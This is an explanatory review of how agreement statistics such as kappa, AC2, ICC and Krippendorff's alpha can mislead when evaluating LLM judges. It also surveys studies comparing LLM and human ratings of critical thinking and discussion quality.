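An LLM judge's measured agreement with human raters depends on the statistic as well as on the scores. The same scores can give 84% agreement and a kappa of 0.11. Some statistics measure whether the judge and the human give the same score, while others measure whether they rank the conversations in the same order, and a judge can do one without the other.

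### Agreement by chance

Exact agreement is the share of conversations that the judge and the human give the same score. Within-one agreement also counts scores that are one level apart. Both are easy to understand but can be high for a judge that barely distinguishes good reasoning from bad.

Suppose a teacher and a language model judge each sort 100 student conversations into adequate and inadequate. Each rates 90 of them adequate. They agree on 82 adequate conversations and 2 inadequate ones, so exact agreement is 84%. But the judge rates as inadequate only two of the ten conversations that the teacher does. A judge that rated every conversation adequate would agree with the teacher 90% of the time.

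Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. If the judge had assigned its 90 "adequate" labels at random, both raters would have labeled 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of conversations "adequate" and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% "inadequate". C is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The judge that labels every conversation "adequate" has a kappa of 0.

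Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If the teacher and the judge had each called half of the conversations adequate, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. Some researchers consider this a flaw and prefer a statistic by Kilem Gwet, AC2, which uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance:

C = T × Σ p(1 − p) / (q(q − 1))

Here q is the number of levels, p is the share of all ratings at a given level, and Σ is the sum over the levels. AC2 can give partial credit for scores that are close but not equal, and T is the sum of the credits for every possible pair of scores. With two levels and no partial credit, C is 2p(1 − p). In the example, C is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC2 is about 0.80.

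An AC2 of 0.80 is a fair summary of whether the two raters usually give the same label. It is badly misleading for a school that wants to find students who need help, because the judge that calls every conversation adequate scores higher, at 0.89. The table of counts is the most useful thing a developer can publish here, because it shows that the judge with an AC2 of 0.80 found two of the ten weak conversations.

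Leaving out hard cases can also inflate a percentage. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on a benchmark where people had compared pairs of chatbot answers. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Chance agreement, the explanation Norman and colleagues give, can account for only part of that gap. If the three labels (first answer better, second better, tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be about a third, and the judge with the highest kappa, which had 85% raw agreement, would have a kappa of about 0.77. Its actual kappa was 0.51. The raw percentage leaves out comparisons that the humans called ties, and judges may well do worse on those.

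### Scores on a scale

Ordinary kappa treats a 1 against a 4 as no worse than a 3 against a 4. Quadratically weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more. For this reason it was the main measure in AACSB's *Scoring Students’ Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026), a comparison of AI scores with those of 10 or 11 faculty raters on a 0–4 rubric. The formula reduces to:

weighted κ = 1 − D / E

D is the average squared difference between the two scores for the same conversation. E is what that average would be if the judge's scores were shuffled at random among the conversations. Because the differences are squared, a three-level disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-level disagreement.

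Suppose a teacher scores 100 conversations on a five-level rubric and gives 25 of them each score from 1 to 4. The judge always gives one point more. Within-one agreement is 100% and exact agreement is 0%. Every squared difference is 1, so D is 1. If the judge's scores were shuffled, the average squared difference would be 3.5, which makes weighted kappa 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71. Many researchers would call that substantial agreement, even though none of the judge's scores match the teacher's.

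Pearson correlation is 1 in this example. It divides the covariance of the two sets of scores (how far they rise and fall together) by the product of their standard deviations, so it measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. Adding a point to every score doesn't change the correlation. The extra point doesn't affect a ranking either, but if the pass mark is 3, the teacher passes 50 students and the judge passes 75.

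Many studies have more than two raters, and not every rater scores every conversation. Krippendorff's alpha can handle both:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is calculated by pairing scores at random from the pool of all raters' scores. Researchers choose how to count disagreement. For labels, every mismatch counts the same, and for numerical scores, they usually square the difference. An alpha of 0 means the raters agree no better than chance, and a negative alpha means they agree less than chance.

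The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the conversations:

ICC for one rater = V / (V + R + N)

ICC for the average of k raters = V / (V + (R + N) / k)

V is the variance between conversations, R is the variance from some raters being harsher than others, and N is the remaining noise. The consistency version leaves out R, so it gives 1 for the judge that always adds a point. The absolute-agreement version includes R and gives 0.72 for the same judge.

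Averaging several raters' scores can raise the ICC considerably. If one rater's ICC is 0.6, the average of two has an ICC of 0.75 and the average of nine has 0.93. A study may report the ICC for the average even though the school will have only one teacher reading each chat. The difference is small only when the raters agree almost perfectly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 short answers written by a small language model. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.967 on average, and the ICC for the average of all nine was 0.996.

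The table gives each statistic for the two examples.

| Statistic | Judge that finds 2 of 10 weak conversations | Judge that always adds one point |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 84% | 0% |
| Within-one agreement | Not useful with two labels | 100% |
| Pearson correlation | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | −0.23 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.12 | 0.67 |
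| ICC, one rater, absolute agreement | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Gwet's AC2 (quadratic weights for the scale) | 0.80 | 0.77 |

### How human error limits agreement

Human ratings contain errors too, and even a perfect judge can't predict random errors. If the errors of the human and the judge are unrelated, their expected correlation can't exceed:

√(human reliability × judge reliability)

With a human reliability of 0.6 and a judge reliability of 0.95, the ceiling on the correlation is the square root of 0.6 × 0.95, or about 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.6 between the judge and the teacher therefore understates their agreement. Dividing that correlation by the ceiling gives about 0.8, an estimate of what it would be without the noise in the scores. The estimate depends on the reliability figures being right, so a study should report the uncorrected correlation beside it.

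If two teachers each have a reliability of 0.6, their scores can correlate at 0.6 at most. A judge could therefore agree with one teacher more closely than the other does just because its scores are more consistent, even if it is no better at recognising good reasoning.

The formula fails when the human and the judge make the same mistakes. If both overrate polished prose, their shared error raises the correlation, possibly above the supposed ceiling. The reliability estimate doesn't detect this error, because raters who all overrate polished prose also agree with one another.

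A reliability of about 0.6 is realistic for human raters grading critical thinking. Many American colleges use the Critical Thinking VALUE rubric from the Association of American Colleges and Universities (AAC&U). It has five dimensions, including evidence and conclusions, each with four levels. In the University of Texas at Arlington's *Measuring Critical Thinking Using AAC&U VALUE Rubrics* (2025), two raters scored each of 299 student papers after a joint training session. Their scores were within one point of each other 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the dimension, but the intraclass correlations (ICCs) were only 0.54 to 0.62.

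The two results are consistent because most scores were low and close together. For example, the average score on the dimension for the student's own position was 1.54. Suppose raters gave 7% of papers a 0 (allowed when a dimension was absent), 45% a 1, 35% a 2, 12% a 3 and 1% a 4, which would produce about that average. Two raters assigning scores at random in those proportions would be within one point of each other 81% of the time. Chance agreement depends on how the scores are distributed, but the university considered it very unlikely because its raters had advanced degrees and training.

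The university does not specify whether its ICCs are for one rater or for the average of two. If they are for the average, a single rater's reliability was only 0.37 to 0.45. In that case, even a judge with a reliability of 0.95 would be expected to correlate with one of these raters at no more than about 0.65.

Raters who had no group training agreed less often. AAC&U's *Using the VALUE Rubrics for Improvement of Learning and Authentic Assessment* describes a 2012 study in which 44 faculty members each scored three pieces of student work on each of three rubrics, one of them for critical thinking. The rate of exact agreement, averaged over the three rubrics, was 32%. Two looser definitions of agreement raised the rate to 57% and 80%.

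Human raters can also agree well on one dimension and not at all on another. In *CLARA* (Xie, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), education researchers rated ten group discussions from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions of collaboration. Two or three people rated each discussion, and GPT-4.1 rated it from the same transcript. Among the humans, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.731 for how the group handled conflict, 0.112 for the context of the collaboration and −0.085 for how compatible the members' working styles were. These estimates are rough because there were only ten discussions, but an alpha near zero means there was hardly any shared human judgement for GPT-4.1 to match.

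The overall alpha was 0.637, higher than the alpha for six of the seven dimensions. It can be higher because it pools all the scores, so it also counts raters' agreement that groups generally scored lower on conflict (47 on average) than on emotional climate (76). Such agreement is little evidence that raters can tell one group from another.

Adding GPT-4.1 as another rater left the overall alpha almost unchanged, at 0.639. Xie and colleagues conclude that its scores fell within the range of human variability. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the new alpha still includes the agreement among the humans, and the humans' scores varied very widely on some dimensions. On average, GPT-4.1's scores were 8.8 points from a human's, while two humans' scores were 10.3 points apart. But GPT-4.1 also tended to give moderate scores, which are rarely far from any other rater's.

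### The alternative annotator test

None of these statistics comes with a threshold for deciding whether a judge is good enough to use. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes or no answer by comparing the judge with each human rater in turn.

1. At least three people rate the same random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the judge rates them too.
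2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, she calculates how closely the judge matches the remaining people, and how closely the person set aside matches them. For labels, closeness is the share of people matched. For numerical scores, it depends on the size of the differences.
3. She calculates the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
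4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε (epsilon). The allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. She repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

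Suppose three teachers give Lena's chat a 3, a 3 and a 2, and the judge gives it a 3. If we set aside the third teacher, the judge's score matches both remaining teachers' scores and the third teacher's score matches neither, so the judge wins. If we set aside the first teacher instead, the judge's score and the first teacher's score each match one of the two remaining scores, so they tie.

Passing the test justifies using the judge for the same task instead of recruiting another rater like those in the sample. It doesn't show that the judge is as good as those raters, because the test gives the judge an allowance of 0.2. For example, if an expert does at least as well as the judge on 90% of items and the judge does at least as well as the expert on 75%, the gap is 0.15. That is within the allowance, so with enough items the judge wins the comparison.

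Passing the test also doesn't show that the ratings are valid. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test always gives the humans' majority label or average score, so that judge would share any faults the humans have in common. Weak or careless raters can also make the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the humans agreed.

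A judge can pass the test on one quality and fail it on another. When Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ratings of news summaries, most passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. The small model Mistral-7B passed on consistency, mainly because its scores were lopsided in a similar way to those of the human raters, who gave the top score 89% of the time. Its correlation with the human ratings across all four qualities was just 0.12. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare scores more weight.

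*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani et al., 2026) used the test in a study of 13- to 15-year-olds who solved science problems with a chatbot. GPT-4o won against every human rater at scoring the students' final answers from 0 to 2. This result justified using GPT-4o to mark those answers, but it is not evidence that GPT-4o can grade how well the students questioned the chatbot. The study measured that from the students' recorded choices, such as whether they asked a follow-up question.

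The original test requires the same people to rate all the items, which is often impractical with long conversations. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, the judge passes if the fall is reliably less than a tenth of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the humans' alpha. For example, if the humans' alpha is 0.6, their disagreement is 0.4, so the fall must be reliably less than 0.04.

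Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95. The outcome depended mainly on the task, so a judge that passes on one task still needs to be tested on others.

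In simulations, judges that labelled items at random began to pass the test when the human raters' alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Under that advice, researchers should not use it for the compatibility or context ratings in the CLARA study until the human raters agree more closely.

### Why repeatable scores can be wrong

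Developers without enough human ratings sometimes use statistics that need only the judge's own scores. Many of these statistics come from classical test theory, which treats each score as a true value plus random error and is also the source of the ceiling formula above. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, September 2026) showed that these statistics can describe the texts being scored more than the judge.

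Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions out of prepared sentences, so he knew which points on a ten-point checklist each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked each point as present or absent, and 180 of its outputs were usable. It marked 4.7% of the points incorrectly.

The first statistic, KR-20, measures whether the points on a checklist go together, so that answers containing one tend to contain the others:

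KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − S / V)

KR-20 is K/(K − 1) × (1 − S/V), where K is the number of points, V is the variance of the total scores, and S is the sum of p(1 − p) over the points. For each point, p is the share of answers marked as containing it. Haiku's marks gave a KR-20 of 0.522 and the correct marks gave 0.523, so this figure doesn't measure Haiku's reliability as a judge.

In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. An ICC also depends on how much the answers differ, so a judge will look less reliable in a class of similar students than in a mixed one, even if it makes the same errors.

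Errors can raise KR-20 when they occur together in the same answers, as Haiku's tended to. If Haiku's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. A judge of critical thinking would look more consistent for the same reason if one overall impression influenced its scores on every dimension (the halo effect).

Even a perfect judge scores below 1 on the other two statistics, although they seem to measure how often a judge's pass or fail decisions are correct. The dependability index compares how far scores lie from the pass mark with how much error they contain. With pass marks from four to seven points, Haiku's decisions were correct 90% to 96% of the time, but the dependability index ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. For a perfect judge, it was 0.54 to 0.68. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85 for a perfect judge because it estimates whether decisions would hold up if the checklist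 were a sample from a larger set of points.

Zhu's experiment used one model and unusually simple answers that repeated the checklist sentences word for word, so the error rate in realistic grading is probably higher than 4.7%. The argument about what the statistics measure does not depend on that rate.

Repeated runs with the same prompt measure only the random variation in a judge's output, as Zhu points out, so the judge still has to be checked against correct answers. In Tiwari's study, LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from 2024, gave identical scores in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, but its correlation with the human average was only 0.275. Its scores were also 23 points too high on average, on a scale of 0 to 100. Human error can't explain the low correlation, since the average of the nine raters was almost perfectly reliable. Norman and colleagues likewise found that Qwen 3 8B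 had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 but strongly favoured answers in one of the two positions.

Zhu recommends varying the wording of the judge's instructions to show how much its scores depend on phrasing. To learn whether the judge is right, researchers need correct answers for at least some texts, and they should report its errors in each direction. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so a pass mark based on its scores would let too many answers through. For critical thinking, human ratings are only an error-prone substitute for correct answers.

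## Agreement with human raters on critical thinking in dialogue

Researchers have rarely compared an LLM's critical thinking scores for a conversation with human ratings of the same conversation. The most direct comparisons involve two chatbots built to assess critical thinking. Other studies cover related qualities, such as whether pupils back up their claims in class or how far an online discussion gets towards a conclusion. Agreement depends heavily on the quality being rated. In one study, the correlation between the same model's scores and human ratings ranged from 0.05 to 0.74 across qualities.

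### Chatbots that interview and debate

In *Beyond Self-Report*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) present Multi-Agent Scenario-based Assessment (MASA), which interviews people about situations that call for critical thinking. They designed it to improve on a questionnaire, the California Critical Thinking Disposition Inventory (CCTDI). The version they used has 70 items covering seven dispositions, including truth-seeking, open-mindedness and inquisitiveness. They argue that people's answers to such items show how they see themselves rather than how they behave.

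MASA divides the work among four agents, which by default all run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

1. The Orchestrator takes the seven dispositions in a fixed order and invents a scenario for each.
2. The Socratic Inquirer asks the questions. It encourages people who give very short or hesitant answers, and presses people who give long answers for examples and reasons.
3. The Evidence Curator checks, from the third round on, whether the answers are clear enough to score. If they are still unclear after five rounds, the person has to choose between two options, such as suspending judgement or refuting the claim.
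4. The Inference Arbiter picks out the relevant remarks, weighs how consistent they are, and gives a score from 10 to 60 with a written explanation.

The forced choice fills a gap in the evidence, but it also turns the interview back into a questionnaire item for the people who were hardest to assess. The Curator's published prompt has a simpler rule, which is to score after five rounds however much evidence there is.

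To test MASA, Li, Yu and colleagues recruited 70 people from various majors at a research university. Each completed the CCTDI and then talked to MASA for 15 to 25 minutes, mostly in Chinese. Three experts in educational psychology and critical thinking assessment rated the transcripts on the same seven dispositions. MASA's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.882, with a weighted kappa of 0.740 and an ICC of 0.751. The CCTDI's correlation with the experts' average was lower, at 0.720, and a difference that large among 70 people is unlikely to be due to chance.

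It is much less clear that MASA measures critical thinking better than the questionnaire does. The experts and MASA scored the same transcripts, while the CCTDI scores came from a separate task. If a participant was tired, wrote fluently or got an easy scenario, that affected the transcript but not the questionnaire. MASA would therefore have an advantage in matching the experts' ratings even if both instruments measured the dispositions equally well. A fairer test would have experts rate the participants on something else, such as a real decision about conflicting sources, and check which instrument predicts those ratings better.

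Both instruments also measure dispositions, which correlated only weakly with skill in the large American study. A high MASA score is therefore weak evidence that someone can tell a good argument from a bad one.

MASA's evidence about behaviour is also indirect, because its scenarios mostly ask people what they would do. In one published example, the participant imagines reading that a new data analysis technique is 50% more efficient than traditional methods. The participant first says this sounds great. The Inquirer then asks what they would do before recommending it to their team, and they say they would pause, check who published the article and look for independent tests. MASA gives them 52 out of 60 for truth-seeking.

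That score rests on the participant's second answer, which came after a question implying that something should come before the recommendation. The question would probably count as an inappropriate hint under the standard Khan Academy applied to ProctorBot. Without prompting, the participant accepted the claim. People who know they should check sources can easily say so in an interview and then not do it. Li, Yu and colleagues set out to close this gap between intention and behaviour.

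The three experts had a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, of 0.443 and an ICC of 0.975. Fleiss' kappa was much lower because it treats any difference between ratings as complete disagreement. The experts often gave different ratings, but the differences were small compared with those between participants. The ICC is also higher because it is for the average of the three experts' ratings. It implies an ICC of about 0.93 for a single expert, which fits the average correlation of 0.933 between pairs of experts.

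MASA therefore agreed with the experts less closely than they agreed with one another. Noise in the human ratings can't explain much of this, because their average had a reliability of 0.975. MASA's ICC (0.751) was also lower than its correlation (0.882), which means that its scores differed from the experts' in level or spread, and that it is better at ranking participants than at matching the experts' scores.

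Li, Yu and colleagues also tested whether MASA needs all four agents, using 1,161 simulated people instead of human participants. GPT-4 wrote a profile of each person, including how they judge sources and respond to counterarguments, and the simulated people completed both the CCTDI and the interview. The full system's scores had a weighted kappa of 0.768 with the simulated CCTDI scores, compared with 0.633 for a single GPT-4o model that both held the conversation and scored it. Replacing the Curator with a fixed three rounds per disposition lowered kappa to 0.674, and removing the Arbiter's step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.744.

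From this they conclude that the Curator matters most. Removing it did lower weighted kappa the most, but removing the Arbiter's reasoning raised the average error more (from 5.56% to 8.39%, compared with 6.35% without the Curator). Neither change had much effect on the correlation, which stayed close to 0.89. All these comparisons measure agreement with a simulated self-report questionnaire, the kind of instrument MASA was meant to improve on, so they don't show whether a single GPT-4o would agree less well with the human experts.

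Li, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that simulations in which GPT-4 both writes and assesses the profiles may test the model's consistency with itself. They also warn that MASA may underrate people who think well but write little or have limited command of the language, and they recommend it for feedback rather than high-stakes decisions. MASA costs an average of $0.41 per person, which a school could afford for feedback.

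The second chatbot scores how people argue. Park and Seo (2025), in *Assessing Critical Thinking through a Multi-Agent LLM-Based Debate Chatbot*, assessed argumentation skills, such as constructing and analysing arguments, separately from intellectual standards, which are criteria for the quality of reasoning. Their multi-agent version's scores had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.78 with human evaluators' scores, and 97.37% were within one point of them.

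An argument made in a debate is more direct evidence of reasoning than a statement about what one would do, so this result is better evidence of critical thinking as a skill than MASA's is. The ICC is more informative than the within-one rate of 97.37%, which could come from as few as 38 ratings, with one of them more than a point off. Both figures are for Park and Seo's multi-agent version. They also built a single-agent version, and only a comparison of the two on the same debates could show whether dividing the task helps.

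### Classroom discussions

Classroom raters usually score the discussion rather than one student. In *Multi-Dimensional Performance Analysis of Large Language Models for Classroom Discussion Assessment*, Tran, Pierce and colleagues (2024) used 112 transcripts of English lessons from 31 fourth- and fifth-grade classrooms in a Texas school district. Human raters had scored videos of the lessons from 1 to 4 with the Instructional Quality Assessment, an established rubric. Two people scored 32 of the videos, and the intraclass correlations (ICCs) between their scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.98.

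The researchers automated four of the rubric's 11 dimensions. Two assess whether the teacher links students' contributions and presses students for evidence or reasoning. The other two assess whether students link their contributions to one another's and support claims with evidence or explanation. Each score is essentially a count. For example, a lesson gets a 4 if students give good evidence three or more times, a 3 if they do so twice, and a 2 if they do so once.

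The dimension closest to critical thinking is supporting claims, but its standard suits nine- to eleven-year-olds. In one lesson, a student asked to explain who a character called Justin is says that he stands up for another character and is nice to him. The raters labelled this a strong explanation. A lesson with three such remarks would get the top score, whatever the other students said.

The models were Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, two small open models from 2023. Each produced scores in several ways: giving a score directly, counting the relevant moves in the transcript, quoting the moves so that a program could count them, or answering yes or no for one turn at a time, with the four previous turns as context. The table shows weighted kappa with the human scores. It also includes BERT, an older kind of language model that the researchers had trained on labelled transcripts, and a later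 result on the same lessons.

| Method | Teacher links ideas | Teacher presses for reasons | Students link ideas | Students support claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score, Mistral | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Counting in the full transcript, Mistral | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Quoting moves from excerpts, ten examples, Mistral | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Yes or no per turn, no examples, Mistral | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
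| Yes or no per turn, ten examples, Mistral | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Trained BERT | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Yes or no per turn, selected examples, Llama 3 8B (2025) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

With the same model and lessons, switching to turn-level scoring raised weighted kappa for supporting claims from 0.49 to 0.77. Kobler and colleagues also got better results from turn-level scoring. However, the rubric for the Texas lessons counts moves, which favors turn-level scoring, so the result may not apply to a rubric for judging whether a whole line of reasoning is coherent.

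Results also depended on the choice of examples, and the best sets included near misses, such as a student who supports a claim weakly. Without them, Mistral's kappa for supporting claims fell from 0.77 to 0.69. In *Improving In-context Learning Example Retrieval for Classroom Discussion Assessment*, Tran, Litman and colleagues (2025) selected examples for Llama 3 8B separately for each turn. Their system looked up similar examples, ranked them by how much they were likely to help, and kept a fixed mix of clear cases and near misses, which gave the figures in the last row. With one fixed set of examples for every turn, the same model scored 0.79 for supporting claims and 0.64 for students linking ideas.

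The two 2023 models were very inconsistent across repeated runs. The researchers ran each method three times and took the majority score. When that score was a 2 or a 3, all three runs had agreed on it less than 20% of the time, with one exception across all methods and models. Agreement was higher on 4s, largely because a 4 covers any count of three or more, so a run that found three examples and a run that found six would both give a 4. When the researchers compared the exact counts, all three runs matched in only 16% to 26% of these cases. Current models may be much more consistent, so these figures are best read as a historical baseline.

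Scores that agreed better with human raters were not always more useful. The lessons came from a randomised trial of coaching for teachers. The human scores showed that coaching improved both students' support for their claims and overall discussion quality, and so did the BERT scores. Of the four best combinations of model and method, only Mistral with yes-or-no questions showed both effects, although nearly all of the four combinations' kappas matched or exceeded BERT's. One possible reason is that the LLMs' scores usually varied less between lessons than the human scores did.

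### Cognitive presence in online discussion

The Community of Inquiry framework, a theory of learning through discussion, includes a scheme for online courses that researchers often treat as a measure of critical thinking. The scheme measures cognitive presence, or how far participants get in working out an answer together. It has four phases: someone raises a problem (triggering), people offer ideas and information (exploration), they combine these into an explanation (integration), and they apply or test it (resolution).

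The best-documented recent comparison is in *Designing Human-GenAI Interaction for cMOOC Discussion Facilitation* (2026), a study of a five-week Chinese online course on AI for teachers. Two trained people coded 562 forum posts and replies, agreeing with a kappa of 0.898, and settled their disagreements with a third expert. GPT-5.2 coded the same posts and replies, and its kappa with the final human codes was 0.803. The researchers then used GPT-5.2 to code the rest of their 6,579 posts and replies.

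That kappa covers social codes, such as thanking or agreeing with someone, as well as cognitive ones. Of the eight cognitive codes, only suggesting ideas had a higher kappa (0.809). Expressing a different viewpoint or bringing in information had 0.773. GPT-5.2 agreed somewhat less with the human coders on combining several viewpoints (0.673), which is harder to recognise from a phrase or two. The figures for individual codes are less certain than the overall kappa, since the human coders found only 30 cases of combined viewpoints, against 218 of suggested ideas.

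The forum discussions were also mostly agreeable. A chatbot in the discussions could take one of four roles, including the Critical Inquirer, which was meant to respond to polarised views. In the first two weeks, the system chose that role for 2 of 625 draft replies. The 0.803 is therefore very weak evidence of how well GPT-5.2 would code a real dispute.

Other results are similar but harder to interpret. *Guiding Online Students' Cognitive Presence in Asynchronous Online Discussion*, a conference paper from April 2026, reports a kappa of 0.79 between GPT-4 and human coders. GPT-4 was more accurate when the prompt included several examples. *Leveraging LLMs Online Forums* (2025) used more than 1,500 posts from an introductory online course and a graduate computer science course. Its best Llama-based systems agreed with human coders on over 92% of posts. Agreement of 92% would mean a kappa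 of about 0.89 if the four phases were equally common, but only about 0.70 if 85% of posts belonged to one phase and 5% to each of the others.

Trained classifiers remain an alternative. In *Real-Time Scaffolding of Critical Thinking*, Tu, Chen and Yu (2026) trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 17,627 hand-coded sentences. It reached an F1 score of about 0.70, averaged over the categories. An F1 of 1 means that a classifier finds every case and raises no false alarms. Tu and colleagues use the model in live graduate discussions to detect the phase of each post, so that an AI agent can respond in a way meant to promote critical thinking.

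However, a post can reach a later phase and still be poorly reasoned. Suppose Lena's classmates discuss school start times in a forum. One mentions the school where marks went up, another says that teenagers need more sleep, and a third combines the two points to conclude that later starts definitely raise marks. The third post counts as integration, which is a later phase than a post that only asks whether the new maths teachers could explain the rise, but the question shows better critical thinking. Raters could therefore agree perfectly on the phases and still leave the quality of the reasoning largely unmeasured.

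### Students' chats with AI and group debates

Studies of students' chats with AI mostly use LLMs to rate how actively students engage. In *From Dialogue to Task* (2026), an AI coder sorts conversations with the ICAP framework, which distinguishes passive, active, constructive and interactive learning. A student who works with the material without explaining her thinking is active, while one who develops an understanding with the chatbot over several turns is interactive. The coding rules are based mainly on the student's messages and use the chatbot's replies only for context, which reduces the risk of crediting the student with the chatbot's ideas.

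The researchers in that study set the minimum agreement in advance at a kappa of 0.60 between pairs of coders and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 among three. They then discussed disagreements and revised the coding rules until every category met both. This is a sensible way to improve the rules, but the final figures were bound to meet the minimums because the revisions continued until they did. The next step is a better test. A researcher recoded 200 new conversations without seeing the AI's codes.

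Models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. In *Measuring Cognitive Engagement in Collaborative Discourse with an Extended ICAP Framework* (2026), people and agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 coded group discussions. Agreement was consistently high among the people and moderate to fairly high among the models, but only moderate between people and models. Unlike in the Texas lessons, examples coded by humans did not reliably help the models. This may be because the tasks differ. A few examples can show a small model when to answer yes, but they are less useful for showing where one level of a theoretical scale ends and the next begins. Both the people and the agents revised their definitions of the middle levels most.

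Vague definitions also affected GPT-5-mini in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026). It scored how well students took up what a tutoring chatbot had said, on a scale from 1 to 5, and two people then read each chat and said whether they agreed with the scores. On 20 chats from MathTutorBench, a benchmark for AI tutors, they agreed 57.5% of the time on average. That is low, especially since raters who can see a score may be inclined to accept it. But the two people also often disagreed with each other (AC1, a chance-corrected measure like AC2 but without partial credit, was 0.315). The main difficulty was a score of 2, which depended on whether the student had added anything to a direct answer.

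The clearest breakdown of agreement by type of reasoning comes from debates among people. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 391 groups of three American adults used a text chat to discuss a policy question, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored each message with the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme for judging political debate. The index includes how well people justify their positions and how they treat counterarguments, which are both close to critical thinking.

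To check the scores, the researchers had three crowd workers rate each message in a sample of 108. They compared the workers' median scores with Gemma's on the 89 messages that both labeled relevant to the policy. On about 8,000 messages, they also compared Gemma's scores across three runs and with Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The table gives the correlations.

| Quality scored by Li, Qian and colleagues | Gemma with itself | Gemma with Gemini | Gemma with people |
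|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Effort to build consensus | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Respect for groups | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Total score | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

All three correlations are high for level of justification, so Gemma seems to be good at detecting whether someone has given reasons. Its scores for counterarguments agree much better with Gemini's than with people's. With only 89 messages, the true correlation with people could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.31 to 0.63, but even 0.63 is below the correlation of 0.77 with Gemini. The two models may score respect for counterarguments by a standard that the crowd workers didn't use.

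The crowd workers could also be wrong. On the simpler question of whether a message was relevant, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.553, compared with 0.980 across Gemma's three runs. Noisy human ratings would lower the correlation even if Gemma were right. Expert ratings of the same messages would help settle this.

For respect for groups, the correlation with human scores is almost zero, even though the scores matched exactly on 73% of messages. Most messages got the same score, so there was little variation to correlate. The total score has a correlation of 0.70 but matched exactly on only 14.6% of messages. A teacher who used it to grade one message would often be more than a point off. Li, Qian and colleagues compared types of preparation for the discussion using averages over whole groups, which are steadier than scores for single messages.

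Humans still do much of the coding in studies that focus on students' critical use of AI. In *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (2026), two of the researchers hand-coded how students had used LLMs in critical thinking tasks, for instance to get feedback on their own ideas or to generate answers from scratch. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) examines how 44 students evaluated a chatbot's suggestions. The researchers scored the students' evaluation of information on an existing scale and developed categories from the reasons students wrote for accepting or adapting suggestions. Half of the students sent three messages or fewer, so a judge reading only those chats would often have very little evidence to grade.

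### What remains untested

None of these studies asks an LLM to score critical thinking in an ordinary chat like Lena's and compares the result with expert ratings. MASA comes closest, but it conducts an interview about imagined situations. Kobler and colleagues used ordinary chats but rated whether students were exploring or seeking answers. Globerson and colleagues report human ratings of conversations only for collaboration. The studies also lack participants of Lena's age. The pupils in Texas were nine to eleven, and most other participants whose background is known were university students or adults.

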